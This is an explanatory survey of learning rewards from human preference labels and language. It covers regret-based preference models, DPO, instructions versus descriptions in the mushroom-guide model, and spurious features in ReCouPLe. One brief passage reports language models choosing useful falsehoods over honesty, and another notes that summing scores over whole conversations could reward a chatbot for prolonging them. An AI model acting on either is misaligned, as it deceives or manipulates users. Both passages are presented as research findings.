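If chance plays no part, a clip's regret is the value of its starting state minus the sum of its return and the value of its final state, with both state values assuming the best possible behaviour from then on. Regret therefore depends partly on where a clip leaves the agent. In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car scraping along a wall and escaping. The first has the higher return, because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret.

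### Which model fits people's labels

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues needed people whose reward function they already knew. They taught workers on Mechanical Turk a delivery game in which a van drives around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 labels from 50 people remained.

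Each model's score was its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to a person's actual choice. Guessing at random has a loss of 0.69. The return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57%. The regret model did better but still left much of what people chose unexplained. A separate test supported the regret model's main idea. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

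With only 18 to 91 labels, reward functions fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the return model. With 181 labels or more, reward functions fitted with either model always led to near-optimal driving.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

Even with unlimited labels, the return model can leave the goal undetermined. Suppose every step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. The return of every two-step clip rises by 4, so the differences between clips stay the same and people who compare returns give the same labels. But the agent would now collect points forever by avoiding the goal.

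This happened in the delivery game. Knox and colleagues had added some clips that continued past the end of the game. Every step after the end is worth 0, so these clips gave the fitted rewards a fixed zero point. When they left these clips out, the return model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1.

The second gap arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. Buying it is worthwhile only if the prize is above 10. A person who compares returns and never errs gives the same ranking whether the prize is 9 or 11: winning, then not buying, then losing. A person who compares regret prefers buying if the prize is 11, even in a clip where the ticket loses, and prefers not buying if the prize is 9.

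Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels based on regret always identify the best policies in the environment where people gave the labels. The proof doesn't show that the fitted reward will recommend the right policy in a different environment.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if people judge clips by regret but engineers assume they judge by return, the standard method fits optimal advantages and then treats them as rewards. The return and regret models both give every step a number, add up the numbers in each clip and put the difference between the totals into the logistic formula. They differ only in whether the numbers are rewards or optimal advantages, so the numbers that best explain labels based on regret are optimal advantages.

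If the numbers are exact, this mistake leaves the best policies the same as under the true reward. In the example with the goal, a step towards it has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. The best possible total is 0, and an agent can get it only by taking a best action every time.

Using the advantage as reward is a case of potential shaping, like the bench on the walker's route, with each place's state value as its potential. The agent finds out whether a step was right without waiting to see where it leads. In a test with 100 simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from the fitted function than from the true reward. But they didn't need to learn by trial and error, because they could have taken the action with the highest fitted number in each place.

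### How errors create loops

The fitted numbers are never exact, and if both clips are the same length, labels can't correct an error that adds the same constant to every step's number, because the formula gives the same result with or without it. If the numbers are all 1.5 too high, for example, a step towards the goal might get 1.5 and a step away −0.5. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards then gains 1 point each time it steps away and back, so it never finishes. The dog that paced outside its door was in the same kind of loop. An agent that takes the highest-numbered action still walks straight to the goal, because adding a constant doesn't change which number is highest.

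If the rewards are too low, every loop loses points, so the agent finishes as soon as it can. That would be a mistake for a robot that is supposed to keep patrolling.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated labels based on regret. Over 1,080 runs, they compared agents that treated the fitted numbers as rewards with agents that took the highest-numbered action. The two did equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop gained or lost points and whether the right policy ever finished.

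The clips that continue past the end of the task also helped here by moving the highest number in each place closer to 0, though not all the way. Another fix is to subtract the highest number in each place from all the numbers there, which made the two kinds of agent perform identically. Knox and colleagues advise against this in practice because the subtraction could change which policies are best if people had actually judged by return.

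### When actions have new effects

Even an exact advantage function can mislead an agent in a new environment. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step. From a quay, it can drive to its destination by road in 6 steps, or it can board a ferry, which takes one step and leaves it one step from the destination. The ferry route takes 2 steps in total, so boarding has an optimal advantage of 0, and the advantages along the road route add up to −4.

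Now the ferry company moves the landing to a place where the remaining drive takes 9 steps, along a road that hasn't changed. A van with the true reward compares 10 steps by ferry with 6 by road and takes the road. A van that uses the old advantages as rewards still counts 0 for boarding and 0 for each step of the drive from the new landing, since those were always the best steps to take from there. The road route still totals −4, so this van takes the ferry.

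If the advantages are exact, the old best policy remains optimal under the mistaken reward however the effects of actions change, because the highest advantage in every state is 0 and the old best actions always receive that reward. In new surroundings, the fitted function therefore leads to the same behavior as a copy of the old policy, even though it looks like a statement of what matters.

This conclusion is derived from the definitions, not from an experiment. The 2023 paper mentions only in passing that reward functions might generalise better when the effects of actions change. The closest experiment is in the 2022 paper, which took rewards fitted to the human labels, tested them on 100 new maps of the delivery game, and found no significant difference between the return and regret models. But those rewards were weighted sums of six game features, such as coins and sheep. They couldn't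 encode which way the van should turn on a particular street, so they could hold little information specific to the old map.

A designer who wants to recover the reward from the advantage needs to know how the old surroundings worked. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, derived a formula for all the rewards that share a given best policy:

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) + \beta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\beta(s')]$$

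They assume an agent that also gets a bonus, weighted by α, for varying its actions, which makes the first term the optimal advantage. β can be any function of the situation, and the last term averages it over the situations an action leads to in the old environment. Each choice of β gives a reward that fits the old behaviour equally well, but different behaviour may be optimal under that reward once actions lead to different situations.

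### A second reading of language-model training

In chatbot training, a "clip" is usually one answer to one prompt, and training makes answers with high fitted scores more likely. If the scores are rewards, this is odd for a conversation, because training optimizes only the score of the current answer, as if the discount factor were 0 and the rest of the conversation didn't matter.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot a vague question. A clarifying question gives the person nothing useful yet but leads to a much better answer on the next turn. A system that considers only immediate reward would undervalue that reply. If raters have already taken into account where the conversation is likely to go, their labels reflect advantage, and training is right to favour the highest-scoring reply. Knox and colleagues argue for interpreting the labels as advantage, which leaves the calculations unchanged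 and removes the need to assume a discount factor of 0.

Their case rests on consistency and on how people labelled clips of a delivery van. They didn't study how people compare chatbot answers. The choice of reading would matter in practice if a developer added up scores over whole conversations. If typical answers scored above zero, longer conversations would get higher totals, and a chatbot would be rewarded for keeping the user talking.

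### Direct preference optimization

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same labels without first fitting a separate scoring function. It starts with a copy of the language model as a reference. An answer's score is how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the reference was:

$$\text{score}(y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

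Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the reference model. The parameter α sets how strongly the method keeps π close to π_ref. DPO puts the difference between two answers' scores into the logistic formula and adjusts the model to make people's choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 10%, and training has changed these probabilities to 20% and 5%. With α = 1, the scores are log 2 and −log 2, so the formula predicts that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. If they prefer it more often than that, training pushes the probabilities further apart.

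Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, show that this score, for the best policy, equals the optimal advantage in a task that also penalises departures from the reference. DPO avoids one of the mistakes described above because it never passes an advantage to a second stage of training as a reward. But it turns the labels directly into a policy, so it doesn't produce a separate reward function that a planner could use elsewhere.

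*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) applies a similar idea to clips with many steps. It assumes that people judge by regret and trains the policy to make the steps in preferred clips more likely.

### Who made the clip

Optimal advantage measures an action as if perfect behaviour would follow it, but the agent in the clip may have been far from perfect. Cho and colleagues argue that a learner which ignores this can attribute the effects of an agent's bad behaviour to its environment. For example, if a bad driver gets a poor outcome on a good road, the learner may conclude that the road is risky. Cho and colleagues therefore label each clip with the policy that produced it. Their version of regret compares the best possible return with the return that policy would go on to achieve.

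They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with computer-generated labels based on estimated regret. In the hardest setting, the clips came from policies with different success rates, and each clip appeared in only one comparison. The new method succeeded in 66% of attempts on average, compared with 40% for contrastive preference learning. A method that fitted a reward under the return model and then trained on it reached 58%, even though the labels came from regret. That method used a much larger system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing one preference model over the other, but the result agrees with Knox and colleagues' finding that learning often still works despite the mistake.

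Kim and colleagues adapted the method to language models, where the answers in a set of labels often come from several models. On Arena-Hard, where another AI model judges the answers, their method raised a small Qwen model's score to 60.1%, compared with 44.5% for DPO. But KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels and doesn't use regret, reached 63.9%. The training labels were also synthetic. The results support keeping track of where answers come from more than they support any claim about how people judge them.

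### What raters believe about the learner

The regret model assumes that raters know the best course of action and expect the agent to follow it from then on. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the return and regret models that requires raters to know less. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) questions the second assumption. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best choice for a perfect driver, but a rater who expects the car to wobble may prefer a longer route.

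In one experiment, some people watched a video of a self-driving car behaving well, and others watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair faster and the other more cautious. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash chose the more cautious clip significantly more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers that people were extremely confident about.

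Labels from raters who overestimate the learner can lead it to take risks it can't handle. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents that made random moves half the time. Labels based on the assumption of perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the agent's real ability. But for agents that made random moves only 10% of the time, labels based on the assumption of perfect control did better, with 3.11 compared with 1.47. The researchers recommend showing raters representative examples of the agent's current behaviour before asking for labels.

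### Changing the question

Designers can also try to get people to choose clips the way a given formula assumes, rather than look for a formula that fits how people already choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this, mostly in the delivery game. The researchers showed each clip's return or regret next to it, taught people to calculate one or the other, or changed only the question people were asked.

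The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage judgments by return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage judgments by regret. The table shows whether people's labels moved significantly towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

| Change | People per group | Towards return | Towards regret |
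|---|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people, then test them in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people, then test them in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes | No |
| Change the question in a game with chance events | 10 | Not tested | No |

Displaying the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Teaching is more practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating when they moved to a new game. There was also less room for improvement in the new game, because untrained people's preferences already fitted the regret model better than the preferences of people trained to judge by return fitted the return model.

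Rewording the question had small and sometimes unexpected effects. In the game with chance events, a tunnel could take the van to a random place. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider where the van ended up, including any luck. Instead, their labels moved significantly towards the regret model, which leaves luck out.

Labels that agreed more closely with a preference model didn't always produce a better reward function. People who had learned to judge by return did so more consistently than the control group, but the rewards fitted to their labels led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right reward with the return model.

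Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of label and telling the learner which is which. A learner would know more with both than with either alone, because judgments of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgments of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

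## Mushroom guides: when people give instructions and when they give descriptions

People who teach by talking mix instructions with descriptions of what matters, and they rarely say which is which. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues worked out when a helpful speaker should use each, and what a listener can learn from the speaker's choice.

### Nine kinds of mushroom

In the model, a guide who knows the value of every mushroom says one thing to a tourist who knows none of the values. The tourist then visits one or more patches, each with three different kinds of mushroom, and picks one mushroom from each patch. A mushroom's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its pattern.

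| | Green (+2) | Red (0) | Blue (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted (+1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Solid (0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Striped (−1) | 1 | −1 | −3 |

An instruction names one of the nine kinds of mushroom, as in "take the spotted red one". A tourist who takes it literally picks that kind wherever he finds it and picks at random elsewhere. The instruction is a partial policy because it specifies what to do only in some situations.

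A description gives the value of one colour or pattern, as in "blue is −2". The tourist applies it to every blue mushroom and assumes everything the guide didn't mention is worth 0 on average. He then chooses using the earlier formula for noisy choice, with β = 3. He almost never picks a blue mushroom if there is another colour in the patch, but he chooses at random between mushrooms that seem equally good to him.

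### Advice for one patch or for several

The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. The *horizon*, *H*, is the number of patches the tourist will visit, and so the number of choices he will make with her advice. At *H* = 1 she is in effect supervising him, and the longer the horizon, the more he acts on his own. She scores each thing she could say, *u*, as follows:

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

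The present term is the tourist's expected reward in the first patch after he hears *u*. The future term is his expected reward averaged over all 84 patches that can be made from the nine kinds.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a striped blue one. If the guide tells the tourist to take the spotted red one, he earns 1. A third of all patches contain that kind, and he earns 1 there too. In the other patches he picks at random among the other eight kinds, which are worth −1/8 on average. The future term is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1/8) = 0.25, and at *H* = 2 the instruction scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.63.

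"Blue is −2" helps the tourist less in the first patch. It keeps him away from the striped blue mushroom, but he still has to guess between the two red ones, so he earns about 0.50. In later patches he averages 0.96, because only one patch in 84 is entirely blue.

| What the guide says | First patch | Later patches | *H* = 1 | *H* = 2 | *H* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
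| "Spots are +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Spots are +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best for a tourist who visits only one patch. If the tourist visits two, both of the true descriptions that help in the first patch score higher than the instruction, and at *H* = 4 "blue is −2" scores almost twice as much as the instruction. From *H* = 5 the best choice is "green is +2", although it doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms. A nearly perfect simulated guide went through the same stages, first directing the tourist to the spotted red mushroom, then describing blue, and finally describing green.

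Over all 84 possible first patches, guides who could only give instructions reached the highest possible average, 1.75, at *H* = 1, but guides who could only give descriptions did better at longer horizons. An earlier workshop paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), reported that simulated guides who could give both used only descriptions once *H* was above 2. Instructions did better when each patch had more mushrooms, because a single colour or pattern then identifies the best mushroom less often.

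Descriptions earn more than instructions at long horizons only because the later patches differ from the first. If every patch had the same three mushrooms, the tourist would earn 1 per patch from the instruction and 0.50 from "blue is −2", however many patches they visited. When the patches differ, even the best instruction for later use, "take the spotted green one", averages only 0.75.

### Three ways to listen

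The tourist described so far is a *literal listener*, who uses only what the words mean. A *pragmatic listener* also considers why the guide said this and not something else. He uses Bayes' rule to work back from her words to the values she probably has in mind:

$$P(w \mid u, s, H) \propto P(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(w)$$

Here *w* is the set of values for colours and patterns, and *s* is the first patch. The first factor on the right is the probability that a guide with those values would say *u* if she chooses by the noisy-choice formula using the scores above.

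A literal listener who hears "take the spotted red one" can't use the instruction in a patch with no spotted red mushroom. A pragmatic listener notices that the guide preferred it to the solid red one, concludes that spots are probably worth more than a solid cap, and later prefers spotted green to solid green. He can also learn from what a description leaves out. If the guide says "green is +2", he infers that the patterns probably matter less, because otherwise she might have mentioned one.

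These inferences depend on the horizon the listener assumes. Suppose the guide was thinking only of the first patch, but the listener believes she chose her words to help him in ten patches. He will conclude that spotted red mushrooms are worth looking for everywhere, when she had only named the best of a poor selection there. In the workshop paper's simulations, listeners who assumed too long a horizon for a guide with *H* = 1 did worse in later patches than the literal listener.

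Sumers and colleagues therefore added a third listener, who infers the horizon together with the values instead of assuming it. In a simplified case, the guide chooses between only two of the sentences in the table, "take the spotted red one" and "blue is −2". With β = 3, she gives the instruction 82% of the time at *H* = 1 and 23% of the time at *H* = 4. If the listener initially thinks both horizons are equally likely, an instruction raises the probability of *H* = 1 to 78%, and a description raises the probability of *H* = 4 to 81%. The full model makes this calculation for every combination of values and horizons.

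The listener can thus tell from the form of a sentence how widely to apply it. He treats an instruction mainly as a comparison between the three mushrooms in front of them, and a description as information that also applies to other patches. This distinction would have helped the beginner who was told "take that one" and spent the rest of the season looking for brown mushrooms.

### Ninety-nine human guides

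To test whether people speak as the model predicts, the researchers recruited 119 people online to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 pieces of advice. The guides saw one patch and were told that the tourist would visit zero, one or three others without them. They then used menus to give either an instruction or a description. They never found out how their tourists did, so they relied on their own sense of what would help.

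People mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit (*H* = 1) and descriptions to those with more. The change from *H* = 1 to *H* = 2 was large (p < 0.001), and the change from *H* = 2 to *H* = 4 was much smaller (p = 0.04). Almost everyone used both forms.

The researchers then gave the advice to simulated listeners. The table shows each listener's average reward in later patches, where picking at random earns 0 and always picking the best mushroom earns 1.75. It also shows the total regret of a listener who made 25 choices and learned from the results as well as the advice.

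| Listener | Reward in later patches | Regret over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes *H* = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes *H* = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener who inferred the horizon did slightly but significantly better in later patches than the one who knew it. People didn't follow the theory perfectly, so their choice of words apparently revealed more about how they were thinking than the tourist's itinerary did. In the regret test, the listener who knew the horizon did better, probably because a listener who is unsure of the horizon is also less sure of the values.

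Assuming the wrong horizon reduced performance less here than in the simulations. Even the listener that always assumed *H* = 4 did better overall than the literal one, although a third of the horizons in the design were 1. The researchers set the pragmatic listeners' β to 3 because that value worked best on the same data, but the listener that inferred the horizon scored at least 0.85 at every value they tried.

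Pragmatic listening raised the average reward from the 1,203 instructions by 0.42 and lowered the average reward from the 1,569 descriptions by 0.07. A learner therefore gains most from considering the speaker's reasons when it is told what to do. When it was told what matters, it did slightly better in this experiment by interpreting the description literally.

The literal listener also had a problem in the regret test, because in 57% of cases the instruction named something other than the best kind of mushroom. If told to take solid green mushrooms, he kept taking them even after experience had shown him that spotted green ones were probably better. He learned fast at first, because the instruction named something good, but later fell behind.

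The experiment left out much of what makes real advice difficult. Each guide could say only one thing, with no questions or second attempts, and the guide and tourist both knew what every word meant. The descriptions were also unusually exact, since few people could say that green is worth 2 on a scale from −2 to 2. Each choice was separate, so the tourist never had to plan. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a model of longer tasks would need descriptions of how the world works as well as of rewards.

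### Useful exaggerations

Pragmatic listening did slightly worse on descriptions because a pragmatic listener expects guides to exaggerate, and so discounts a true "spots are +1" a little. In the example above, the false "spots are +2" helps the tourist more than the true "+1" at every horizon. He sometimes picks a worse mushroom by chance, and the exaggeration makes him more likely to pick the spotted one.

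Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) had already studied this effect in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, using simulations of a similar game with coloured shapes. Speakers who chose their words only to improve the listener's next decision told the truth 36% of the time. Their listeners earned 1.28 on that decision, while listeners whose speakers simply said something true earned 0.54. In other situations, listeners given the same advice earned 0.52, slightly less than the 0.54 earned with truthful advice. Speakers who also considered a wider range of situations were more truthful.

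The 99 human guides almost always gave true descriptions, even where an exaggeration scored higher under the model. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, presents a later model in which the speaker has two aims, to leave the listener with true beliefs and to help them act well. But when people could only say a particular false sentence or stay silent, they were more willing to say it the more it would help.

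That comparison comes from *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024), in which language models of the time played the guide. When they were free to choose their descriptions, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and usually helpful. Several weaker models became more helpful when they reasoned before answering, but also said more false things. When the choice was between saying one sentence and staying silent, GPT-4 Turbo was stricter than people and refused to say false things, however useful, unless the researchers told it to focus on being helpful.

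### When the person may not be teaching

All the mushroom guides knew that someone would act on their advice. A robot watching a person often can't be sure that the person expects it to learn from what they do, so it has to decide whether to treat their actions as a lesson. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan describe a robot that knows it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. A person who is allowed on the grass is equally likely to take either route when not teaching, but when teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

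Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she is just going somewhere, it lowers that probability to 33%. If it assumes she is teaching, it lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she wasn't thinking about the robot, assuming she was teaching makes it rule out something that may well be true.

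Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is always at least as costly as the opposite one, in any task where person and robot want the same result. Their argument compares four pairings of a person and a robot:

1. If the person is teaching, a robot that assumes so does at least as well as a literal robot, because its assumption is right.
2. A literal robot does at least as well with a person who is teaching as with one who isn't, because teaching is by definition an attempt that helps such a robot or at least does no harm.
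3. If the person isn't teaching, a literal robot does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, because this time the literal robot is right.

The second and third steps together show that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that assumes a person is teaching when they aren't. The proof doesn't establish how large the difference is, and it assumes that people can teach a literal robot without making things worse.

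To explain why the literal robot did better even with real people who were trying to teach, Milli and Dragan looked at the demonstrations, which came from the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues. People who were showing a partner the rules revisited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people playing for themselves. But not everyone taught in this way. The model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70.0% of the people who were meant to be teaching, while the model of ordinary play was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just playing.

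In simulations with that mixture of teachers, the robot that assumed people were teaching it fell to 90% accuracy, while the literal robot was hardly affected. The mixture explains only part of the result, because the first robot would still have been ahead at 90%. Real people must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

A more realistic model of people, which mixed teaching with ordinary play, predicted their steps far better, but a robot that used it was still no better at working out the rules. Milli and Dragan showed that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring what they want. Most of the better predictor's advantage may come from demonstrations that fit only one goal, which any reasonable model would interpret correctly. Inference goes wrong on ambiguous demonstrations, and the better predictor may do worse than the other model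 on those.

Sumers and colleagues cite this work as a reason to infer the horizon instead of assuming one, and in their experiment that worked. The difference may arise because speech gives clearer clues. Anyone can hear whether a sentence is an instruction or a description, but a second visit to the same square could be meant to teach or could just be hesitation. The mushroom experiment was also an easier test, because even a guide with *H* = 1 is trying to help, and every remark in the study was meant for the listener.

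### Teachers who could write anything

Instructions made up 43% of the mushroom guides' advice, but imperatives were rare in the game from the first section, where Sumers and colleagues let teachers send their partners whatever messages they liked.

The horizon model may partly explain the difference. Each pair played ten levels with new objects every time, so a remark about where to go in one level was of little use in the next. The teachers also wrote after their partner had moved, when it was too late to follow an instruction. The mushroom model does not cover praise, because the guide speaks before the tourist has done anything.

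The researchers also built artificial learners and trained them on one form of feedback at a time. The most successful learner reached 58.2% of the best possible score on 100 test levels after learning from descriptions, 50.4% after evaluations and 31.7% after imperatives. Imperatives probably did worst because a message such as "top left would have been better" counted in favor of every object in that corner, good or bad.

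This learner used two shortcuts that resemble pragmatic listening. It treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it lowered its estimate of whatever the teacher hadn't mentioned. With 47 live teachers, it averaged 42.8% of the best possible score over ten levels, close to human learners' 44.3%. Unlike the artificial learner, the humans had also seen their scores after each level.

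### Showing and telling

A larger 2023 study with the same short title as the 2020 one, *Show or Tell?*, compared language with demonstration. Teachers again knew which objects were worth collecting, and either sent messages or replayed the level while their partner watched. The eight kinds of object differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. In the first experiment, some of the 208 pairs had a simple rule, such as blue objects being good, while others had one that combined several features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes".

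After ten levels, learners said which of the eight kinds were good. Those taught through language answered more accurately, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who had watched demonstrations tended to infer rules that were too simple. If the teacher had collected mostly triangles, a learner might conclude that all triangles, and only triangles, were good.

Artificial agents showed a similar pattern in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023). Demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. Language was also less affected by an incompetent teacher.

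People in these studies taught rules about which objects are good, and such rules suit language. *Show or Tell?* (2020) notes that people still teach dance, cooking and surgery largely by demonstration, even though those fields have large specialised vocabularies. Teachers using language can also leave things out. In the same study, many teachers who could see everything named the most valuable objects immediately but mentioned the worthless ones later or never.

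The second experiment of 2023, with 284 pairs, tested why language had worked better than demonstration. In half of the conditions, the teacher could see where the good and bad objects were, but not their colours, shapes or fillings. As in the 2020 study, this hardly affected demonstrations, because most demonstrators played as well as they could. The demonstrators found this easy, but their partners struggled to work out a complicated rule by watching them.

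Teachers who used language did much worse without the features, and even with simple rules, their partners scored lower than partners who watched demonstrations. Their messages were longer but described particular objects, such as "top left the top 2 are negative". A learner couldn't use this in the next level, where the top left corner held different objects.

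## Preference labels with a stated reason: the large box and the red box

Teachers can also say why they prefer one clip to another, which adds a description to the preference label. Suppose a woman wants a robot arm to fetch a box big enough for her child's toys. In every pair of clips she sees, the arm picks up a large red box in one and a small blue box in the other, and she always prefers the clip with the large red box. A reward function that scores boxes by size fits all her labels, but so does one that scores them by redness. If the robot later finds a large blue box and a small red one, the second function will make it wrongly choose the small red one.

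This example is from *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). Redness is a *spurious feature*, one that accompanied the preferred choice in training but was not the reason for it. The right-hand end of the level in CoinRun was also a spurious feature.

More labels of the same kind would not help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a guarantee for unlimited labels, but it covers only the kinds of pair that people compared, and nobody compared a large blue box with a small red one. An engineer could add such a pair, but only if she suspected that colour was a problem, and the clips may also differ in lighting, position or background. The remark "because it is larger" rules out all of these differences, including colour, as the reason for the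 preference.

### Splitting the reward along the reason

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, represents clips, tasks and reasons as lists of numbers, all of the same length. A neural network called the encoder turns each clip τ into a list φ(τ). A ready-made language model turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ. Training changes only the encoder. The method computes a clip's reward, written φ·θ, by multiplying the matching numbers in φ and θ and adding up the products.

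ReCouPLe then treats each list as an arrow and splits the clip's arrow into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\psi\cdot\psi}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The calculation works the same way with two numbers as with hundreds. Say the task is θ = (1, 0), the reason is ψ = (1, 1), and the encoder represents the clip of the large red box as φ = (4, −2). Then φ·ψ is 4 − 2 = 2 and ψ·ψ is also 2, so the part of φ along the reason is (1, 1) and the rest is (3, −3). The dot products of these parts with θ give rewards of 1 and 3, for a total of 4. The clip of the small blue box is represented as (0, 0), so its reward is 0.

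With these rewards, the logistic formula gives the woman's label a probability of 98%, so ordinary training has little left to correct. But suppose the 1 reflects the size of the box and the 3 reflects its colour. With the colours swapped, the large blue box gets 1 and the small red one gets 3. ReCouPLe prevents this by adding three terms to training:

1. The part of the reward along the reason has to explain the label by itself. In the example it differs by only 1 between the two clips, which gives the label a probability of 73%, so training increases the difference.
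2. The rest of the reward should be the same for both clips. Here it differs by 3, and the penalty is the square of that, 9.
3. The part along the reason may not exceed a set share of the total. This leaves room for other things the task needs, such as a secure grip.

The table shows the rewards before this training and one possible result, in which a secure grip is worth 1 in every clip.

| Box in the clip | Before: along the reason + rest | After: along the reason + rest |
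|---|---|---|
| Large red | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Small blue | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Large blue | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Small red | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Hwang and colleagues also tried a looser version, which lets the rest of the reward differ between clips as long as the part tied to the stated reason differs more.

These terms do not require the reason's arrow to stand for size. If every large box in training is red, an encoder that puts redness along that arrow fits the labels equally well. A second task makes this mistake harder. In the experiments, the larger object was red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, but both tasks gave the same sentence as the reason. An encoder with redness along the arrow would get the placing labels wrong. A learner without reasons can still reward red in one task and blue in the other, because each task has its own θ.

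### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues tested the method in ManiSkill, a robot simulator, where an arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. After training, they swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward was higher for the correct clip. Random guessing would score 0.5.

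The table gives averages over three training runs. The learners in the lower four rows trained on two tasks for the picking columns and on four for pulling. The last column gives results on a new task in another simulator, after training on three related tasks.

| Learner | Picking | Picking, from images | Pulling | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, labels only | 0.540 | 0.167 | 0.867 | – |
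| Several tasks, labels only | 0.600 | 0.167 | 0.907 | 0.547 |
| Several tasks, extra loss for the reason | 0.620 | 0.290 | 0.913 | 0.553 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 0.820 | 0.707 | 0.860 | 0.663 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 0.633 | 0.433 | 0.867 | 0.627 |

The first learner scored 0.980 on picking with the original colours. After the swap, it scored far below chance when it worked from images, because it favoured the cube with the familiar colour in five out of six pairs.

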